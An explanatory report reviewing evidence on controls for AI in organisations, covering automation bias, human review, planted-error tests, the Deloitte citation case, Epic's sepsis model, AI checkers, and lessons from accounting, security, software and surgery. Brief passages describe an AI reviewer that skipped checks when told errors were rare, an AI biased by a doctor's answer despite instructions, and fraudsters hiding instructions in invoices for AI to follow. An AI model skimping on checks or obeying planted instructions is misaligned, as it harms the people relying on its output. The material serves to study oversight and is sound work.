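Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. For example, a claims handler might follow an AI assistant's recommendation to reject a flood claim, even though the customer's photographs show a flooded kitchen.

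*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

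These figures don't apply directly to hospitals, which probably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate system would mislead radiologists less often, but would also give them less reason to stay alert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers will therefore probably approve more mistakes if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

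### When a human reviewer improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The combination may still have done better than the weaker of the two. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI system 85%, and the two together 80%. The AI has helped the doctor, but giving the doctor the final say has made the decisions five percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone.

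According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, combinations of people and AI did best on creating content and on tasks where people outperformed the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and letting people make the final decision lowered accuracy.

Models have improved a lot since 2023, so an ordinary reviewer would probably raise average accuracy on fewer tasks now. But human review can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy. A bank might accept a few more small mistakes if a reviewer stops one disastrous payment. The pooled results don't show how often reviewers do that.

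Law and policy have relied heavily on human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed about 40 such policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Human review was still becoming the default safeguard in US government policy in 2026, according to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

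### Experiments with newer AI

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 doctors answered written questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

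In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random. The AI's best-supported mistakes may also have been its most plausible ones, which would have fooled more doctors even without a source. Still, the result is a warning for organisations that require an assistant to cite its sources as a safeguard. The assistant used Llama 4 Scout, an open model well behind today's best, and a better model would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

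In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts judged whether a measurement from tissue samples was above or below 25%. AI advice led them to change their answer in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so the advice added nine mistakes overall.

Those 38 are about 7% of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right. That percentage isn't comparable with the result of the skin study, where doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions in which a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often experts accepted wrong advice, but their errors became larger. The analysis was only descriptive, but it is relevant to a claims handler with 150 files to get through in a day.

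### Making people decide first

One remedy is to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this kind of interruption a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports earlier evidence that these interruptions reduce over-reliance more than explanations do, but that people find the most effective ones frustrating.

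Controls on AI don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three controls failed to reduce bias in decisions about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants between them, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. A link to the exact paragraph of an insurance policy may therefore help a reviewer more than a long account of the AI's reasoning.

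In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 US doctors did better when they saw an AI's opinion before or after writing their own diagnosis. Those who saw it afterwards could revise their answer. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

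The AI alone scored close to 90%, so following its advice usually helped. The researchers didn't deliberately add errors to that advice, so the trial doesn't show whether deciding before seeing it protects people when it is wrong.

The conversations suggest that the doctor's answer may also have biased the AI. The AI received that answer along with the case, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore hide the first opinion from the AI as well.

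Another option is to combine separate answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models did better than either doctors or AI alone, because people and models make different mistakes. This would be too expensive for every insurance claim but might be worthwhile for the largest.

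### Reviewing only some cases

The best evidence on any of these controls comes from a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancer.

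The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to give reasonable confidence that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), without increasing false alarms and with less work for radiologists.

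This trial followed real patients and counted the failures that matter most. But it tested AI support as a package, so we can't tell how much of the result came from choosing which mammograms got a second reader. An insurer could use a similar design to decide which claims need a second review, but only if it had a score that reliably identified the difficult ones.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

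Planting errors, such as a wrong refund in a bank's approval queue, can show how well reviewers catch mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

That false alarm rate would be a serious problem where real errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 AI outputs were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch about nine of them and raise 98 false alarms, so someone would have to check about 107 objections to find the nine real errors.

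The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they recognised that the AI's rating was wrong, so a manager who counts only objections may overestimate how many mistakes get fixed. Planted errors could be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so it is probably most useful to compare the same reviewers before and after a change.

### Deloitte's refunded report

Review can also fail because nobody does it properly. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000.

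DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* includes correspondence in which a journalist told the department on 22 August 2025 that a welfare academic had found many errors in the final report. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also gave the wrong title for a real article and used that article to support a design that, according to the academic, the article's author had argued against.

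Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR, which had approved AI only for analysing computer code, complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised without mentioning that AI was the likely cause.

Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about its use of AI. It later repaid A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value.

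Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a special review, and the firm sent the department a corrected version of its report on 26 September. In an apology letter the next month, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The September version needed more corrections, which the department published in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

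The case is weak evidence of how many errors a careful reviewer would catch, because anyone who looked up Crawford's supposed works in a library catalogue could have found the problem in minutes. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, but the department had paid for independent assurance and could no longer rely on the report's references.

### Testing a sepsis model in other hospitals

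In 2018 Epic, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, released a model that alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of the stays, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Of the roughly 6,900 stays it flagged, 843, or about one in eight, were sepsis cases. It also found only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

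Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives Epic's own figures as 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic had defined sepsis differently, based partly on the treatment patients received, and the model used antibiotics as one of its signals. It may therefore have learned to recognise patients doctors were already treating. A hospital could easily miss this if it checked only the developer's figures.

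Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in Epic's own.

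Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

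The second version was clearly better, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. These figures are for alerts set to catch 60% of cases at each health system. The alert threshold needed to do that ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The comparison also left out 10–30% of sepsis cases, because the second version gives no score in the first hour without a blood count.

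Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis but did not measure whether its alerts saved lives. Their findings also don't reach every hospital that needs them, and more than 100 organisations were still using the model's first version in August 2025.

### How many hospitals test their own tools

In a 2023 survey, 61% of US hospitals that used AI or other predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospitals, reports that in 2024, 58.1% monitored such tools after launch. Most of those did not continuously check for drift, a gradual change in performance. A hospital with ten models could answer yes to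 these questions after testing only one, so the figures probably overstate how much testing takes place.

Since then, hospitals have adopted generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. An AUC can't measure whether a note is accurate, so someone has to compare the note with the recording and look for invented symptoms or a missing allergy, which is much slower than calculating an AUC.

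### Using AI to check documents

Automated checks are cheap enough to run on everything, and the better ones find many errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they missed different errors.

The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. An automated check may therefore be better at detecting a wrong figure in a contract than a missing clause. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up if a company combined several systems.

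*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), so the rate of false alarms was fairly low. However, they considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

An AI reviewer also needs source documents to check against. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts written by AI and could look up a limited number of facts. It caught none of the planted defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 defective drafts, but a second model that can't open the source documents is clearly a weak control on this kind of error.

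In the same study, the AI reviewer was told that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong (27 ÷ 600 minutes). The reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that error rate. A company that told its AI reviewer that errors were rare might therefore get no checking.

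These were laboratory tests, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes real use at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI reviews to human ones. Among committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are opinions, not a count of errors, but they suggest that AI checks work better alongside human review than in place of it.

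### Monitoring and staged release

Monitoring can show whether a model is getting worse. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that a model for diagnosing COVID-19 had an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. A hospital that saw only the fall from 0.74 to 0.66 might conclude that the model was failing, although its performance was roughly stable over the whole period. These results cover one model and don't show whether monitoring prevented any harm.

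How long a fault takes to detect depends partly on how often someone checks for it. If a hospital checks a model every three months, the next check will come, on average, about six weeks after a fault begins. Some outcomes, such as interval cancers, also take time to appear.

A staged release starts with a few users and expands if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault but makes the fault harder to find. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake with 1% of patients, and a hospital first tries it on a ward that admits 30 patients a week. After four weeks, there is about a 30% chance that the mistake has not happened once. The hospital would need to run the trial for longer or on several wards to have a better chance of seeing it.

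A hospital can also run two models side by side, as the bank might when it replaces its dispute model. In Wong and Currey's study, the old sepsis model kept scoring patients silently after the new one took over the alerts, which made it possible to compare both on the same patients. But a silent run doesn't show how staff respond to alerts, so it can't reveal automation bias, which arises only when people see the machine's answer.

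### Training, policies and documentation

A quiz straight after a training course measures what people remember rather than what they do at work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a better kind of test. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

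All the doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour training course. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points. The training therefore did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

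*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of Romanian healthcare staff, recommends judging training by outcomes such as how often people override AI and how completely they report incidents. Override rates can mislead, because a doctor who rejected all AI advice would reject the correct advice along with the wrong. An organisation could instead train a random half of its staff, plant the same errors in everyone's work three months later, and compare how many errors each half corrected and how much good advice each rejected.

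An organisation could test a usage policy by introducing it in some departments first and checking a sample of finished documents for undisclosed AI use. Asking staff whether they had read the policy would be much less informative, since the problem at Deloitte was that staff didn't follow its AI policy.

Documentation needs testing with the people who will use it. Chanda and colleagues showed doctors sources, a form of documentation, which seem to have helped the doctors when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

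The table lists the most informative evidence discussed above for each control. For staged release and usage policies, the evidence is related to the control but does not test it directly.

| Control | Study or case | Outcome measured | Were incidents measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of AI advice | Chanda and colleagues | Doctors' accuracy on written questions | No |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Everett and colleagues | Doctors' scores on written cases | No |
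| Selective review | Gommers and colleagues | Cancers that screening missed | Yes |
| Planted errors | *EduPanel* | Share of planted errors that experts caught | No |
| Outside or local testing | Wong and colleagues | Accuracy of sepsis predictions for real patients | Partly: missed cases, but not the resulting harm |
| Automated checks | *To Err Is Human* | Real and planted mistakes found in papers | Partly: real mistakes, but not their consequences |
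| Monitoring after launch | *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* | One model's accuracy over 19 weeks | No |
| Staged release | Wong and colleagues, who ran an old model silently | Accuracy of two versions on the same patients | No |
| Staff training | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Trained doctors' accuracy with right and wrong advice | No |
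| Usage policies | Deloitte's report for DEWR | Whether staff followed a disclosure policy | One incident, with no comparison |
| Documentation, in the form of cited sources | Chanda and colleagues | Whether doctors kept right answers and corrected wrong ones | No |

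## What do accounting, security, software and surgery show about controls?

People have counted failures in accounting, computer security, software and surgery for much longer than they have counted AI incidents. Governments have also made some controls compulsory for certain organisations or from a set date, which lets researchers compare outcomes with and without them. In accounting and surgery, researchers have had more than a decade to check whether the early results hold up.

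How far these results apply to AI depends on how fast things change, how easily people can see a failure and whether anyone is trying to get around the controls.

| Field | Failures that researchers count | Speed of change | Opponents who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Errors in published accounts | Slow | Some managers who want to hide bad results |
| Security | Break-ins and insurance claims | Fast | Criminals, constantly |
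| Software | Changes that break a running system | Fast | Few |
| Surgery | Deaths and complications | Slow | None |
| AI inside an organisation | Wrong or harmful outputs, which often go unnoticed | Fast | Depends on the use |

### Accounting: the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their financial reporting controls every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

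Researchers have tested whether the controls matter by looking at accruals, which are amounts a company records before the cash moves. If a manufacturer ships $100,000 of goods in December and the customer is due to pay in February, the December accounts include an accrual of $100,000. If the customer then pays only $90,000, the accrual was wrong by $10,000.

*The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) found that companies reporting weak controls had lower-quality accruals than companies reporting none. Some of their accruals were abnormally high and others abnormally low, which suggests honest mistakes more than attempts to inflate profits.

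The study also followed companies over time. When auditors confirmed that a company had repaired its weaknesses, its accruals improved relative to those of companies that had not made repairs. This is better evidence than a survey that compares companies with and without an AI policy, because a company's industry and character rarely change much in a year. But a company that repairs its controls may also hire a better finance director, which could explain some of the improvement.

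Investors seem to take the reports seriously. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk*, by the same researchers, linked internal control reports to differences of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the cost of equity, the return shareholders expect.

It is harder to tell whether the law was worth its cost. Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying with Section 404, so Peter Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and below that threshold. These companies are probably much alike, so if their accounts start to differ after the law takes effect, the law is the likely reason. Iliev found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, as its designers intended, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

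That result may not hold for large companies, which can spread the cost of an audit over far more revenue. Market value also reflects only what the law is worth to a company's shareholders, not any benefit to its lenders and employees.

*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some companies near the threshold avoided the law by temporarily reducing their market value in the quarters that determined whether they had to comply. They did this partly by reporting lower earnings. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid the law. This weakens any simple comparison across the threshold, because the companies just below it may include the ones with the most to hide. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting companies by what they were worth before anyone knew about the rule.

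California's and New York's laws on frontier AI also have a size threshold, but far too few companies are near it for a study like Iliev's. The EU's AI Act may be more useful. Its high-risk duties will cover the pricing of life insurance but not the handling of home insurance claims, so researchers could compare how error rates change in each.

Independent confirmation of repairs could work for AI much as it does in accounting. An auditor could check whether a bank had fixed its dispute model, and researchers could then compare the model's errors with those of similar, unrepaired models. However, accountants eventually learn whether an accrual was right, because the cash either arrives or doesn't, while the bank may never learn that it wrongly refused a customer who didn't complain. An auditor's opinion also goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

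### Security: what insurers' claims show

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies of whether security controls are associated with fewer real incidents. Reducing the "attack surface" (the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach) was consistently the most effective measure. Installing security updates quickly came second.

Some of the most detailed figures come from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their claims for cyberattacks. The table converts Marsh's ratios into percentages.

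| Control | How much less likely a claim was at companies with it |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as switching off unnecessary functions | 82% |
| Tight management of powerful accounts | 66% |
| Monitoring of laptops and other devices | 55% |
| Security training | 43% |
| Email filtering | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone | 31% |

Other insurers have found large differences too. Coalition's customers were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim if they had software that its maker no longer supported. At-Bay received claims from 0.19% of customers running Microsoft Exchange for email and 0.07% of those using Google's cloud email.

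As in IBM's studies, confounding may explain much of these differences, because Marsh looked at one control at a time. In a separate study that Woods and Seymour cite, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid to unlock their files, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something like a phone code at login, doesn't help recover locked files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in general.

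The bias can also make security measures look less effective than they are. Financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple statistical comparisons of security measures can give spurious results for reasons like these.

Multi-factor authentication also shows why it matters how an organisation uses a control. In a Microsoft study it reduced the risk of a break-in to an individual account by 99%, yet it came last among the 11 controls that Marsh tested. This may be because companies often leave some accounts unprotected and an attacker needs only one, or because Marsh's clients face more skilled attackers. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. If the same is true of AI, surveys that only record whether a company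 has access controls or a policy will be a poor measure of its risk.

Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, and 11 of the 18 studies came from industry, usually without outside review. But an IT team can mostly carry out the measures that did best with free public guidance, so commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the ranking.

### A trial of phishing training

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a harmful link or revealing a password. Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

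*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a 2023 trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The trial randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked saw different kinds of training in four of the groups and only an error page in the fifth.

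Trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about vacation policy. If an attacker sent the vacation email to ten employees, the chance that at least one would click was more than 97% with or without training.

The effect was probably small partly because people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but didn't finish it, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken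 it a year before.

Earlier workplace trials were no more encouraging. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a smaller study, they found that training helped slightly, but an email warning of consequences worked as well. Caputo and colleagues found that training made no significant difference. Training has looked much better in laboratories, where volunteers actually read the material.

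In Marsh's figures, claims were 43% less likely at companies with security training, but in the randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, training reduced clicks on phishing links by only about a tenth. The two studies measured different things, and some companies may have better training than UC San Diego Health's. Still, the gap suggests that much of the 43% came from other differences between companies that train their staff and those that don't.

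Of the four fields, security is the most like AI when criminals are involved. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice can try hundreds of wordings and use the one that works, just as a phisher can choose the vacation email. A filter that stops 95% of randomly chosen attacks may therefore stop a much smaller share of real ones. In a Google study, asking users to confirm a login on their own device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

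The comparison is less useful for ordinary AI errors. Misreading a poor scan isn't an attempt to exploit weaknesses in the company's checks, so a control that catches such errors this year may keep working until the model or the scans change. Hardening probably carries over best, because limiting an AI agent's access helps against both attacks and ordinary errors.

### Software: who should approve a change?

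Many companies require a change advisory board of people outside the development team to approve software changes. Such boards resemble AI review boards, and researchers have studied them for longer.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals. Its 2019 research found that formal outside approval was associated with slower delivery, but found no evidence that it was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. An earlier book from the same line of research, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

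DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose an insurer makes ten small changes to its claims assistant's instructions, and wrong rejections suddenly rise after a release. If it releases the changes one at a time, it knows which one to examine, but if it releases all ten after a monthly meeting, any of them could be the cause. DORA recommends having a colleague review each change, running automated tests on it, and monitoring closely after release.

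Boards may also reject very few changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a review by the UK's financial regulator of about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90% of the major ones, and some firms rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, though, because teams may fix bad changes before a board sees them.

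Another important weakness of the survey evidence is that organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA itself observes. Suppose a new approval board cut a company's change fail rate from 20% to 10%. If companies without boards also had a rate of 10%, a survey would show no link between boards and fail rates, even though this board had halved its company's rate.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* supports a more moderate conclusion. In its separate research, sending every change to a board was not associated with fewer failures, but effective change management in general was strongly associated with system availability. The problem may therefore be giving minor changes, such as a spelling correction, the same review as major ones, such as a new payment system.

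For AI, this is a good reason not to send every edited instruction to a review board, but a weaker reason to abolish the board. A broken website is usually obvious within minutes, and engineers can restore the old version. But if a hiring model rejects good applicants, nobody may notice for a year, and by then the applicants will have found other jobs. The decision to use such a model probably deserves outside review, even if small corrections to it don't.

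### AI and software stability

DORA's recent surveys are directly about AI, but only its use in writing software. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how quickly teams deliver changes) and a 7.2% rise in instability (how often those changes go wrong). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that greater AI use was now associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Instability was still linked to worse products and more burnout.

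The researchers treat these results as comparisons between people, not proof that AI caused the difference. The answers are also self-reported and date from mid-2025, before today's coding agents.

DORA (2026) has since published a calculator to help companies estimate the return on AI. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculation assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. At those assumed rates, if AI also helped a company go from 1,000 changes a year to 1,300, its failures would rise from 50 to 78, or by 56%.

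Newer data from software vendors is mixed:

- Faros followed 22,000 developers over two years and found that incidents per code change rose by about 243%.
- DX found that change failure rates had become more volatile, with many organisations moving three percentage points up or down against an industry benchmark of 4%.
- CircleCI examined more than 22 million automated software checks from August 2026. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, reports that success rates had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were fixing failures sooner.

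Faros and CircleCI could both be right, because CircleCI mostly sees faults that tests catch before release, while Faros counts incidents in live systems. All three companies sell tools to software teams. A company can get a better answer by tracking how often its own changes fail with and without AI, using a definition of failure set beforehand.

### Surgery: one checklist, two results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) describes how surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world started to use a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The teams paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies.

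After surgical teams began using a checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. These were large reductions for such a simple tool, and many health systems adopted it.

The Canadian province of Ontario was one of them. From July 2010 it required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted one:

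| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Chance could explain both of the small falls in Ontario, but the checklist may still have had some effect. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The study was large enough to make a reduction of much more than 20% unlikely, whereas deaths in the 2009 study almost halved.

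One explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist, as Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist, argued in a 2014 editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*. Hospitals reported about 98% compliance, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is still washing his hands. This would be decoupling, in which a formal procedure is separate from how the work is done. Leape also thought three months was too short for teams to change their habits.

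The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so deaths could have fallen for other reasons. Staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk of dying, which left less room for improvement.

Later studies suggest that the checklist can work. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using the stepped-wedge design described earlier for the insurer. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. In South Carolina, deaths fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme and rose slightly elsewhere. The hospitals that finished the programme may have been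 unusually motivated, so the Norwegian trial is the stronger evidence. The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but requiring hospitals to report its use probably helps much less.

Surgery has two advantages that AI governance lacks. Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone used the checklist, so better monitoring doesn't raise the recorded death rate the way it can raise the count of AI incidents. Operations also change slowly enough that a checklist from 2009 is still useful, while an AI checklist from 2023 might not cover agents. However, no one is trying to defeat the surgical checklist, so its results are little evidence of how well controls work against fraud.

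The difference between using a control and reporting its use also matters for AI. Suppose an insurer requires claims handlers to tick a box confirming they have read the file before accepting the AI assistant's recommendation. Soon nearly every file would have a tick. The insurer would learn more by checking its logs to see how many handlers had opened the customer's photographs before ticking the box.
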